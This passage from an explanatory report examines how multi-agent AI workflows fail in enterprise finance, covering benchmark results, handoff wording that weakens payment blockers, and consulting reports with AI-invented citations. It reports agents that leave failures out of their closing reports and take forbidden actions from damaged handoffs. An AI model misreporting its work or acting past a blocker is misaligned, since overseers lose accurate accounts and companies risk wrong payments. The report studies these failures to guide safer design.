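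| Multi-step workflows, subtasks passed | 78% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Multi-step workflows, whole tasks passed | 50% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Single approvals | 80% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Multi-step approvals, whole tasks passed | 40% | GPT-5-mini |

All 12 models did worse on multi-step approvals than on single ones. There are only 20 multi-step approvals, so the best score of 40% represents only eight tasks, but the direction is clear. From the second step on, the approval agent also receives a summary of its colleagues' earlier decisions, but it must still make its own. A finance agent is in roughly the same position when it reads "legal has approved" and still has to check the budget.

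Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 50% of the multi-step workflows but only 42.5% of the single ones. The single workflows also cross departments, and some involve four or five agents, so the label is a poor guide to how much can go wrong. In the single workflows, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro did their own part correctly about 88% of the time, but more than a third of these workflows failed because at least one agent did not do its part correctly.

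The tasks were invented from templates and are mostly about IT and personnel, and the models date from spring or earlier. The operational agents had instructions to act without asking for permission and not to ask the user for information. A company that lets its agents ask questions might do better. The benchmark also can't show how many of the failures come from dividing the work, because no single agent with access to everything attempted the same tasks.

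### How delegation goes wrong

Sometimes an agent fails to delegate work that it should. In one workflow, an agent running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had to send an email, set up a meeting and ask a colleague to change a help article. It did the first two correctly but then tried to make the change itself, although it lacked the tools. In the purchase of the packaging line, a purchasing agent might tell the supplier that the second instalment is on its way but never ask finance to pay it.

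In other cases, the agent sends the request but omits something essential. Yu et al. describe an agent that asked a colleague to write a help article without sending the text. The colleague asked for it, but by then the first agent had stopped working on the task. A person would have found the question in their inbox the next morning.

An agent can also send a request too early. A developer agent asked the testing agent to edit a file in a branch (a separate working copy of the code) that did not exist yet. The testing agent failed, and the developer agent then created the branch but never repeated the request. The same could happen if a finance agent asked treasury to pay an invoice before anyone had entered it. Treasury would report that there was nothing to pay, and the invoice would stay unpaid until the supplier complained.

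The most troublesome failure leaves a wrong record behind: several models created a new record when they could not find the one they were supposed to update. In one task, the agent had to update IT incident INC_051. It typed that identifier into a search that expected a different kind of number, found nothing, concluded that the incident did not exist and opened INC_101 instead. The later agents then updated the personnel case, sent the email and arranged the meeting as planned, all for an incident that should not have existed. The same mistake could be expensive with purchase orders. If an agent is supposed to move the date of the last instalment but can't find the order and creates a new one for €400,000, the company has on paper committed €1.6 million to a line that costs €1.2 million, and an invoice can match either order.

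An agent's report may omit such a failure. An agent running on GPT-5.4 used the wrong name for a calendar and got an error message identifying the mistake, but carried on. Its closing report listed the email and the article but left out the meeting, although the required format had a field for unfinished work.

How well an agent appears to perform also depends on which agents handled the task before it. The agent that maintains help articles did its part in 64% of cases when the task began with it, 47% when the task began at the IT service desk and 34% when it began in human resources. The tasks also differ, so the handoffs don't explain the whole difference. But a company that looked only at error rates per agent would probably try to fix the help-article agent, even though much of the problem lies with the agents that send it work.

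### Multiplying the steps

A simple way to estimate the reliability of a chain is to multiply. If three steps succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and a failure at one step says nothing about the others, then:

Whole-task success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

This explains why long chains are fragile. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Each multi-step workflow in EntCollabBench has three subtasks, but cubing a model's subtask pass rate doesn't reliably predict how many workflows it completes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 78.3% of the subtasks, which gives a prediction of 48%, close to the actual 50% only by coincidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 69%, which gives a prediction of 33%, but it also completed 50% of the workflows.

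One problem is the scoring. The subtasks run in order, and once one fails, the benchmark counts all later ones as failed. The 78.3% is therefore not the success rate of a typical step, because it includes steps that never had a chance. Suppose instead that every step succeeds with the same probability p as long as the earlier ones have succeeded. Then a share p of the tasks survives the first step, p² the first two and p³ all three, and the share of subtasks passed is the average:

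Subtasks passed = (p + p² + p³) ÷ 3

For 78.3% this gives p = 0.883, so the corrected model predicts that 0.883³, or 69%, of the tasks succeed.

| Model | Subtasks passed | Simple model | Corrected model | Whole tasks actually passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 48% | 69% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 33% | 56% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 25% | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 7% | 24% | 5% |

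The corrected model is too optimistic for all four, especially DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4, where it is badly off, because some steps are harder than others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 94 of 120 subtasks. Sixty of these belong to the 20 tasks it completed, which leaves 34 for the 20 it failed. A failed task can contain at most two passed subtasks, so in at least 14 of the 20 it must have passed two subtasks and failed the third.

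The researchers' breakdown across models shows the same pattern. In the multi-step workflows, 77.3% of attempts passed the first step, 61.4% the first two and 24.5% all three. So 79% of the attempts that passed the first step also passed the second, but only 40% of those that reached the third step passed it. In approvals, 61.4% passed the first step, 30.1% the first two and 22.3% all three. The failure rate there was highest earlier, at the second step, where about half of the remaining attempts failed.

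The last step of a workflow is hard because the agent has to combine the results of earlier steps, do its own part and pass any remaining work to the right colleague. In the GPT-5.4 runs, the agent that handled emails, meetings and messages often did this last step, and it completed its part in only 10 of 31 cases. Paying a supplier also comes near the end of a long chain of steps.

Steps in office work depend on each other, even when each is scored separately. A wrong order number spoils every step that uses it. If three steps each succeed 78.3% of the time, the success rate for the whole task can be anywhere from 35%, when failures never fall on the same task, to 78.3%, when they always do. Multiplying the three rates gives 48%, but this assumes the failures are unrelated. A company therefore has to follow whole cases from request to payment and record the handoff at which each failure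 occurred. If most failures occur at one handoff, making all the agents slightly better won't help much.

### When "do not pay" becomes "pending"

A handoff can mention everything that matters and still cause an error because of its wording. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied what happens when one agent tells another that an action is blocked. In each test, one agent read the full file and correctly found an unmet condition, such as a missing approval for sending a document outside the company. A handoff was then written in a particular style, and a separate agent had to choose an action from it without seeing the full policy. The permissions never changed, so if that agent chose the forbidden action, it was because of how the handoff described the condition.

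The researchers ran 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations. They called a blocker deactivated if the handoff dropped it, left out what the next agent needed to act on it, or reduced it to a caveat. The second column of the table shows invented wording for the packaging line.

| Kind of handoff | How it might read | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly | "Do not pay before the acceptance test is signed" | 0% | 0% |
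| Several rounds of compression | "Acceptance test pending" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferred | "Treasury to look into acceptance if needed" | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | "As noted before, the test is a formality" | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Condition absorbed into a plan | "Pay on 30 June, obtain signature afterwards" | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent | "We paid for the last machine before its test" | 38.3% | 24.2% |
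| Apparent consensus | "All departments agree to go ahead" | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Compression that keeps fixed fields | "Status: do not pay. Missing: signed test" | 27.8% | 0% |

Compression damaged the blocker most, but deferring ownership led to about twice as many forbidden actions. A terse note leaves the next agent unsure, but it may still hold the payment. A note that leaves the check to the next agent's discretion comes close to giving it permission to go ahead.

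In a separate comparison of summaries of different lengths, a light summary deactivated the blocker in 25% of cases and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff with two rounds of summarising deactivated it every time, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 54% of cases. With three rounds and some pressure to deliver, that rate rose to 83%.

These percentages don't show how often companies' agents will pay too early. The tasks are synthetic, and the researchers chose handoff styles they expected to weaken blockers. More importantly, they told the last agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and to stop for an explicit blocker but not for a caveat. If a handoff turned the condition into a caveat, an agent following those instructions was almost certain to go ahead. An agent that checks the ERP system before paying would do better, but a company that gives its agent nothing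 else to read is asking it to trust the handoff.

The models also differed widely. GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action in the main experiment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the best overall score in EntCollabBench, took forbidden actions in 43% of episodes without a reasoning phase and 58% with one. A model that is good at completing work across departments may be bad at stopping before a forbidden action, and a company that picks its agents by completion rates would not find this out.

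### The four missing fields

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair the damage. They took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and had two agents act on each one, which gave 128 runs. With the handoffs as they were, the agents took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The researchers then added four pieces of information:

- the stop status, which says that the action is forbidden for now
- the missing condition
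- the authority that can settle it
- the permitted alternative, meaning what the agent may do in the meantime

Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0%, and the share of runs in which the agent recognised the blocker rose from 6.2% to 99.2%.

The stop status mattered most for recognising the blocker. When the researchers left it out and added the other three, the agents recognised the blocker in only 41% of runs and took the forbidden action in 7%. When any one of the others was left out instead, the agents still never took the forbidden action.

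Another comparison used newly written handoffs and added only one field at a time. With no field added, 81% of the agents took the forbidden action. Adding the stop status reduced this to 0%, the permitted alternative to 11% and the authority to 22%. Adding the missing condition hardly helped, at 73%. The handoff "Acceptance test pending" likewise names the missing condition but does not forbid the payment.

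The full repair also replaced the action that the handoff recommended, which makes the result a little less impressive. The agent now read something like "request approval" instead of "send the document", so it may have followed the new instruction without understanding the blocker any better. This hardly matters to a company as long as the money isn't paid out.

### A correct action on a damaged record

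Another way to prevent the forbidden action is to leave the handoff unchanged and have the last agent check for authorisation. When the researchers told that agent to look for visible authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. Giving the agent stricter instructions or the result of a permission lookup brought them to 0%. But the handoffs were unchanged, so 95.3% of them still had a deactivated blocker.

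Someone who judges the system by its final actions would see almost no difference between the two remedies. Suppose the treasury agent receives "acceptance test pending, final instalment due 30 June", finds no signed certificate in the ERP system and holds the payment. The test looks like a success, but the note stays in the file. In July a different agent may use it to prepare the cash forecast and schedule the €400,000, or to tell the supplier that payment is under way. An employee covering for a colleague on holiday may read it and release the money by hand. An auditor who wants to know why the company held the payment will find no explanation in the note.

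The check protects one agent's decision, while a repaired record helps everyone who reads it later. Payments are important enough to do both, particularly because a repaired record is no use if the next agent ignores it. A company testing its agents should read some of the handoffs as well as count the wrong payments. Otherwise it may credit the whole chain for the work of one careful agent at the end.

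### A handoff record for the last instalment

For the packaging line, a good record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Prepare the third instalment of €400,000 under the existing purchase order. If you can't find the order, report this and do not create a new one. |
| Stop status | Do not pay and do not schedule a payment. |
| Missing condition | Acceptance certificate signed after a successful test. On 12 June the line packed 52 units a minute; the contract requires 60. |
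| Authority | The head of engineering signs the certificate. A promise from the supplier or the production manager is not enough. |
| Permitted alternative | Enter the invoice with a payment block. Ask the head of engineering for the date of the next test. Tell the supplier that acceptance is outstanding. |
| Evidence | Links to the payment clause in the contract, the test report of 12 June and the supplier's email about the gearbox. |
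| Done | Purchasing has checked the invoice against the order. |
| Not done or failed | Nobody has answered the supplier's reminder. The supplier's inspection report would not open. |

All the rows fit on half a page. The second to fifth are the four fields from the experiment, and the others respond to failures in EntCollabBench, where agents created a second record, left out material a colleague needed or failed to mention an error.

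The record also has to allow changes. When the head of engineering signs, an agent should set the status to "may pay" and attach the certificate, so that the next reader sees what lifted the block and when. If an agent can lift the block just by writing a more favourable summary, the fields are no better than free text, so the software that holds the payment should take its status from the certificate. This also assumes that the company has already decided who signs, since an agent can't decide that for it.

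### Summaries of summaries

The four fields help when an earlier agent has understood the problem, but they can't preserve what nobody has worked out yet. In long cases, this may be the larger loss. Liu (2026) studied this problem in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small game-like worlds. Each world has hidden rules that fit into a 300-character note. Agents almost always win when the designer gives them such a note and almost always fail without any note.

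Liu compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents that each played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had progressed about as far as the single agent had after four. The notes failed to carry over between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history, depending on the model.

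The loss could come from the change of agent, the short note, or the fact that each note builds on the previous one. Liu separated these with two more chains, which showed that most of the loss came from summarising summaries. In one chain, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier rounds and did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not cause the loss. In the other, the next agent still got only 300 characters, but the agent writing the note could read the complete record first. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was greatest, though the gain was clearest for stronger models. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes then contained 47% of a world's rules instead of 24%.

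Suppose the packaging line fails its acceptance test three times. After the first test an agent notes that a sensor was faulty, after the second that the film jammed, and after the third that the speed was slightly low. Each note makes the problem seem small and nearly solved. The three full test reports might show that the trouble always starts after two hours, when the gearbox is hot. An agent that has only the previous note and the latest report can't see this pattern, and writing the next note more carefully won't recover the missing information.

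Liu also told the writers to record their evidence, to revise the note they had inherited, or to keep a structured list of what they had confirmed, ruled out or left open. None of these instructions made much difference. The four fields succeeded in experiments where an agent had already identified the blocker correctly and only had to pass it on, while Liu's agents were still looking for the rules. A form with good fields preserves what someone already knows, but a company needs the original documents for what no one has worked out yet.

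The worlds are games, and a payables case rarely has hidden rules of this kind. The loss may be close to zero for routine invoices, since Liu found none in worlds that a model understood within two rounds. Disputes, repeated test failures and contracts with several amendments are more like these games. In any case, writing each summary from the full file, and never from the last summary, is an easy remedy.

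### Wrong questions and shared errors

Information also gets lost when an orchestrator tells another agent what to do. Stojanovska and colleagues asked four models to look up simple facts on the web, such as the years five books came out. In one set-up, a single agent did its own searching. In another, an orchestrator had to delegate each question to an agent that could search. In a third, the orchestrator could either delegate or answer from memory.

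For older facts, the set-ups did about equally well. For facts too recent for the models to know, the single agent got 75% right, compared with 66% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 64% when it could choose whether to delegate. One reason was that orchestrators added their own assumptions. When asked about a new novel called *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 told the searching agent to find the release year of a song with that title, and the agent found the song's correct year. An orchestrator in a company could likewise assume that the last instalment is due 30 days after delivery, as is usual in machine contracts, and ask legal to confirm it. Legal could then give an answer that is correct for the usual contract but not for the one in question.

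Errors also went unreported when agents passed results back. When a web page refused access, the single agent could see this and look elsewhere, and it answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 52% to 54% with delegation. Stojanovska and colleagues then told the searching agents to report pages they couldn't open. When GPT-5 had to delegate questions about economic growth, this raised its accuracy from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it achieved alone. The same instruction made another model's results worse. A field for failed attempts is worth having, but these results suggest it won't recover everything.

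How far an error spreads depends on where it enters. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) planted false information in six arrangements of agents that answered quiz questions, using three Qwen models. When the error was in the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Part of this difference is expected, because an error that reaches every agent does more harm than one that reaches a single agent. But it also means that agents with clean information can often correct a colleague's mistake, and that they lose this ability when they all read the same wrong source.

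Agents in a company's different departments all rely on the supplier record, the purchase order and the approved business case. If one of these is wrong, they can all repeat the error. The same thing happens more slowly when each agent copies from the previous handoff. So before the company pays the last €400,000, at least one agent or person should check the signed acceptance certificate itself.

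### One agent or several

One agent with the whole record is likely to do better than several agents when the steps depend on each other, when the facts are new to the model, or when the case only makes sense as a whole. Stojanovska and colleagues compared the two approaches across 32 combinations of model, topic and period, and compulsory delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of them. It did better in ten, mostly with the small Qwen model. That model may perform poorly on long texts, in which case dividing the work helps. Several agents also make sense when the file is too large for one, or when the parts are unrelated, such as 500 separate invoices. The models in this comparison were about a year old, and newer ones may delegate better or handle longer files.

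An agent that reads everything and also requests, approves and makes payments breaks the segregation of duties. But that rule mainly restricts what an agent may do, not what it may read. A company could let one agent read the whole file on the packaging line and prepare the payment, but not release it. A second agent or a treasury employee would then release the money, using the handoff record and with access to the contract and certificate behind it. Liu's result supports this arrangement, since changing the agent did no harm as long as the new one received the full record. None of these studies tested the arrangement on supplier payments, and it reduces confidentiality, because the same file may contain legal advice or personnel matters.

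The complete file also costs more to process than a summary, but dividing the work between agents adds to the cost too. In EntCollabBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed an average of 3.6 million input tokens (fragments of words) for each multi-step workflow it completed, much of it through repeated checks of records and messages between agents. The complete file on the last instalment, with the contract, three test reports and the correspondence, might come to 100,000 tokens. Replacing it with a three-line summary would save little compared with the €400,000 payment.

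## How AI-written business cases and reports mislead decisions

Before treasury pays the last €400,000, someone can check the signed acceptance certificate. But the board approved the packaging line based on a business case, which describes future savings that no delivery record or bank statement can confirm.

### The parts of a business case

An agent writing a business case starts from a question, collects data, makes assumptions where data are missing, and calculates what the proposal is worth. It then cites evidence, compares the options and recommends one. It can make a mistake at any of these steps and still produce a document that reads well.

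A request for a business case often already includes a solution. For example, a production manager asks for a business case for a new packaging line, and the agent writes one. The company's actual problem is that it loses output to breakdowns, and a new line is only one way to deal with that.

The data may be correct and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the maintenance log shows 400 hours of stoppages a year, and the agent assumes that a new line would prevent them all. Some of those hours were lost because the packaging film had not arrived, and a new line would not prevent those stoppages.

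When the file lacks a figure, the agent has to make an assumption. It might assume, perhaps from the supplier's brochure, that the line will last six years and reach full speed in its first week. A controller who makes up a figure usually remembers doing so and can say so if a director asks.

The evidence might be a study in which similar lines cut labour costs by 20%. That study may not exist, it may be about bottling plants instead, or the supplier may have paid for it.

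The options are often just "buy" and "do nothing", because nobody asked the agent to price a repair. The agent then recommends the line as a sound investment with manageable risks, wording that fits a tiny expected profit as well as a large one.

When a person writes a business case or report, readers can often tell what the writer didn't understand, because that part is short and vague or has a note in the margin asking someone to confirm a figure. An agent can write up its guesses as smoothly as the parts it has evidence for, and readers tend to trust smooth writing.

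### A 13.5% error in the savings

A small error in the calculation can reverse the decision. The draft expects the line to save €300,000 a year for six years. Companies usually judge a plan like this by its net present value, which is what the future savings are worth today minus the cost. Later savings are worth less today because the company could have earned a return on the money in the meantime. If that return is 8% a year, €300,000 received in one year is worth €300,000 ÷ 1.08 today, or about €277,800. The same amount received in six years is worth about €189,100 today.

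Adding up all six years is the same as multiplying the yearly saving by a single factor:

Factor = (1 − 1.08⁻⁶) ÷ 0.08 = 4.6229

Net present value = €300,000 × 4.6229 − €1,200,000 ≈ +€187,000

For simplicity, this assumes that the company pays the whole price on the first day and receives each year's saving at the end of that year. It also leaves out tax and any resale value.

Now suppose that operations expects to save €60,000 a year in overtime, because the crew will no longer stay late after breakdowns. Finance has the same €60,000 in its forecast of lower personnel costs. The agent collects the savings from both departments and adds them up. Each department's figure is right and so is the addition, but the company can save the overtime only once. The true saving is €240,000:

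Net present value = €240,000 × 4.6229 − €1,200,000 ≈ −€91,000

The line loses money once you count the cost of waiting for the returns, but the payback period leaves that cost out. At €240,000 a year, the line pays for itself in five years and lasts six, so it looks profitable. Some agents in the Bank-World benchmark made a similar mistake when they deducted the same fees from a merchant twice, although the benchmark did not include business cases.

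The break-even saving is the yearly amount at which the net present value is exactly zero:

Break-even saving = €1,200,000 ÷ 4.6229 ≈ €259,600

This is €40,400 below the figure in the draft, or 13.5%. If the true saving falls short by more than that, the company should not buy the line. The other figures in the draft can reverse the decision too:

| Change to the draft | Net present value |
|---|---|
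| No change | +€187,000 |
| €60,000 of the savings counted twice | −€91,000 |
| The line lasts five years instead of six | −€2,000 |
| Installation costs an extra €200,000 | −€13,000 |
| Savings 7% lower and price 8% higher | −€6,000 |
| Discount rate of 12% instead of 8% | +€33,000 |

A board may well spend its time on the discount rate, because finance people are used to arguing about it. But the value turns negative if the machine lasts just one year less than assumed, while the discount rate would have to reach about 13% to have the same effect.

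Even a correct calculation can mislead if it leaves out an option. Suppose a repair costs €200,000 and saves €150,000 a year for three years. Its net present value is also about €187,000, for a sixth of the money, and the company can still buy a new line afterwards. A draft that compares the new line only with doing nothing would miss the repair option.

Agents also make it easy to request several drafts of a business case. Suppose a production line isn't worth buying, but one draft in four overstates the savings enough to make it look profitable. If the drafts vary independently, a production manager who requests five has a 76% chance of getting at least one favourable draft. The manager may submit that one without any dishonesty, simply because it looks like the best of the five.

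### Finance briefs with nearly perfect citations

*FORCE-Bench*, from July 2026, has agents write company profiles, which are finance documents but not business cases. The researchers all work at Microsoft, and one of the four systems they tested is Microsoft's Finance Agent. They developed the agent alongside the benchmark and acknowledge that this gave it an advantage over the other three, which ran on Claude and GPT models.

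The benchmark has 251 tasks. In 100 of them, the agent answers questions about customers' and suppliers' accounts in a test ERP system. In another 126, it answers questions about the results of listed companies, and in the remaining 25 it writes a business brief, such as a profile of Apple. A language model, GPT-5.2, scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a list of what finance professionals would expect.

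The briefs scored 0.99 to 1.00 for citations, but the researchers did not measure their accuracy because sources on public companies differ and change over time. The benchmark's much lower accuracy scores come only from the ERP questions, where the records contain one correct answer, so those scores don't show whether well-cited briefs are often wrong.

| System | Accuracy on ERP questions |
|---|---|
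| Microsoft's Finance Agent | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 |

A brief earns its citation score mainly by naming a source or giving a link in each section. The score doesn't establish that the source supports the sentence next to it. A director who trusts a report because it has a long list of references is using much the same test. The score also couldn't separate Claude Haiku 4.5's better briefs from its worse ones, because GPT-5.2 gave all 25 the same one.

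Looking up a balance is the simplest part of preparing a business case, so the accuracy scores are not reassuring. However, the test allowed only one minute per question, which lowered the general-purpose systems' scores. In a repeat of the test with more reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 0.26 higher with five minutes than with one. A company that wants a business case can wait that long.

Claude Opus 4.7 typically made no recorded searches for the questions about listed companies. This suggests that it often answered from memory, although the test software may have missed some searches. An agent that relied on memory for a business case could give a price for packaging film that is a year or two out of date.

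### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

More is known about false content in reports that reached the public. In the best-documented case, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the IT system that automatically penalises people on welfare. Soon after the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of by one of his colleagues, and the book turned out not to exist.

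Rudge found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report, including invented academic works and an invented quotation from a federal judge, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. He considered the quotation more serious because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said its staff had used AI just before issuing the report to complete and format the citations according to a style guide, and to shorten an existing summary of a court case. Summarising summaries lost a lot of information in Liu's experiments, though neither task sounds dangerous. The client had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code.

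In the same letter, Deloitte said it had trained the whole team to compare AI output with the sources, and that staff had reviewed the output but had not found every error. Six weeks later the firm's chief executive apologised and gave a different account, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

Deloitte and its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also disagreed about whether Deloitte had disclosed the cause of the errors. Deloitte wrote that it had. The department replied that nobody had mentioned generative AI as the cause, and demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. A spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over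 AI report bungle* (2025), the finance department told the Senate that it had learned of the errors from the media.

Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report in September 2025 and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. Karp, writing in the *Australian Financial Review*, found new citation errors in it, and two academics doubted that their work was relevant to the points it was cited to support. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department replaced the report again in February 2026.

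According to Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, Rudge took the corrections to mean that the original claims had never been based on any particular source. This seems the more worrying possibility. If a writer can replace the references without changing a word of the argument, the references did not support it. Rudge's reading would also explain how Deloitte could be right that the errors did not affect its findings.

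### Five more reports

A second Deloitte report resembles a business case more closely. Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province short of nurses and doctors, paid just under C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that the plan drew on invented papers for conclusions about cost-effectiveness. The plan named one professor as an author of a paper that did not exist, alongside six others, only three of whom she had worked with.

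The accounting firms EY and KPMG published their faulty reports as marketing. EY Canada's report on fraud in loyalty programmes named two partners and a senior manager as its authors, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*. It cited a McKinsey report that does not exist, The Indian Express reported. KPMG's report described how well-known organisations use AI agents. For example, it presented Sara as a chatbot that changes flights for the airline Emirates, but Sara is a robot that can't change flights, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*.

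The remaining two cases involve documents from public bodies, South Africa's draft policy on AI and two reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The details of both cases come from iAfrica.

| Document | What was false | Who found it | Checks or safeguards claimed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia (July 2025) | Up to 20 errors, including invented works and a judge's quotation | A welfare law researcher | Staff training and a review of AI output | Refund of A$97,587 and two corrected versions |
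| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador (May 2025) | At least four invented papers | *The Independent*, a Canadian news outlet | AI used only for a small number of citations | Corrected citations; new tender terms that require bidders to disclose AI use |
| EY Canada (2025) | 16 of 27 cited sources | GPTZero, which sells AI detection software | A company-wide commitment to responsible AI | EY withdrew the report |
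| KPMG (October 2025) | Case studies, and citations of which only 5 of 45 were accurate | GPTZero | Guidelines requiring people to check content and sources | KPMG withdrew the report |
| South Africa's draft AI policy (April 2026) | At least 6 of 67 sources | Article One, a civil rights group, and the outlet News24 | Quality assurance, which the minister later faulted | The government withdrew the draft |
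| ENISA (2025) | 26 of 492 footnotes in one of two reports | Researchers at a German university | None reported | ENISA admitted the errors |

The counts for Newfoundland and EY come from Raconteur, a British business magazine. In November 2026, the consulting firm Accenture faced a similar accusation. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

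Most of these organisations had a rule about responsible AI use or a person in charge of quality, but the rules evidently did not ensure that someone opened each source. None of the organisations in the table found the errors before publication, and in most cases the first person to notice them had no part in producing the document.

### What the cases leave open

These cases are too selective to give an error rate. GPTZero found the KPMG report through an automated search for faulty citations, according to a later instalment of its *Chasing the Hallucinations*, so it was likely to find a report with many of them. GPTZero also profits when people worry about such errors. However, the *Financial Times* verified its findings on KPMG, and all the organisations named in the disputed case studies rejected KPMG's claims, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*.

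The counts also mix different faults. Only five of KPMG's 45 citations were accurate. According to Going Concern, an accounting news site, 28 of the other 40 pointed to a real source but had an altered title or some invented details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to check. The cases do not prove that AI caused every fault. Deloitte admitted using AI for citations, while GPTZero inferred its use in the EY report from the text.

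It is also unclear how many reports are free of such errors. Raconteur cites a survey by the British consultancies' trade association in which 76% of member firms used AI for research and about two thirds for writing. With so many AI-assisted reports, the small number of scandals could mean either that serious errors are rare or that hardly anyone checks. Errors are easier to measure in biomedical journals, because researchers can search thousands of papers at once. According to a study in *The Lancet* that Raconteur describes, about 57 in 10,000 papers contained invented references by early 2026. That is twelve times the share in 2023 but still under 1%.

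All of this evidence concerns references, which are the easiest part of a report to check because software can search for a cited work. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero's tool works this way and found invented citations in papers that had already passed peer review at a leading AI conference. One of the Australian errors would have been harder for such a tool to catch. The report cited a real article under a false title to support a point about modular software, but the article was about the conditions that governments attach to welfare payments. With the correct title, the citation would have passed a search without supporting the point.

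A wrong assumption is even harder for a checker to detect. The sources in the packaging line draft are real, and its figures from the records are correct. Software that tested every reference would find no errors, and the company would still lose €91,000. Only someone who knows what operations and finance each mean by "personnel savings" would notice the double counting.

None of the six cases establishes that a false statement led to a wrong decision. The Australian department kept the substance of its review, and Deloitte defended its recommendations in both countries. The recommendations may be good, but a client who can't trust the references will find that harder to check.

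People also put wrong figures into decision documents without using AI. Australia's health department corrected percentages in an impact analysis of disability reforms in June 2026, after the government had made its decision. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA ‘sneakily’ updates NDIS reforms impact analysis with substantive changes* does not suggest that AI played a part, and the department said the errors made no difference. A journalist found the corrections by comparing the two published versions.

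### Documents that stay inside the company

No such journalist reads an internal business case, and neither do competitors, academics or detection companies. The one for the packaging line might have ten readers, most of whom want the line or have no strong opinion about it. So nobody knows how often AI-written business cases contain serious errors, and the rate could be lower or much higher than in published reports. A company working from its own files might make fewer serious errors than a consultant who needs references to look authoritative, but people probably take less care with a document that only colleagues will see.

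The best-known figures on poor AI work inside companies come from a survey about "workslop", AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each instance took up almost two hours of their time.

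The survey recorded recipients' impressions, and the researchers did not inspect the documents. Recipients had to guess whether AI was involved, and someone who dislikes a colleague's report may be quick to blame it on a chatbot. BetterUp, the coaching company that ran the survey with Stanford University researchers, sells services to employers who worry about how their staff work. The figures cover all kinds of office work, so they are weak evidence about business cases.

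A more basic limit is that the survey counts only poor work that the recipient recognised. An employee who loses two hours to an empty report complains, but a director who enjoys reading the packaging line draft and approves it would answer "no" to the survey.

### How a draft becomes a fact

Once the board has approved the packaging line, its figures appear in other documents. The minutes record expected savings of €300,000 a year. Finance cuts next year's budgets by that amount, removing the €60,000 of overtime twice, once from production and once from personnel. Treasury then bases its cash forecast on those budgets.

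A year later, another plant wants a packaging line too. Its agent searches the company's files for a comparable project and finds the minutes, the budgets and the forecast, which all agree. The agent cites them in the new business case as evidence that the first line saves €300,000 a year. The word "expected" has disappeared, much as "do not pay" became "pending" in the handoffs. The figure in all three documents comes from the same draft, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

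Someone could discover the error from the budgets, because one of the two departments will overspend by €60,000. Its manager will then have to explain why overtime is so high, but probably no one will think to open the old business case.

Published reports spread in the same way, but further. Newspapers were already citing the EY report when GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined it. According to The Decoder, GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls the results "secondary hallucinations", because both people and AI systems reuse what a well-known firm has published. Withdrawing a report doesn't remove its figures from the articles that quoted it.

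Published reports give different figures for Deloitte's Australian refund. The official figure is A$97,587. Raconteur reports A$440,000, which was the price of the whole contract. iAfrica reports $290,000 out of $440,000, where the smaller number is probably the full price converted into US dollars. An agent that looks up the refund for a report on AI risks could cite any of the three and link to a real page that gives that figure.

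## Why human reviewers miss errors in agents' work

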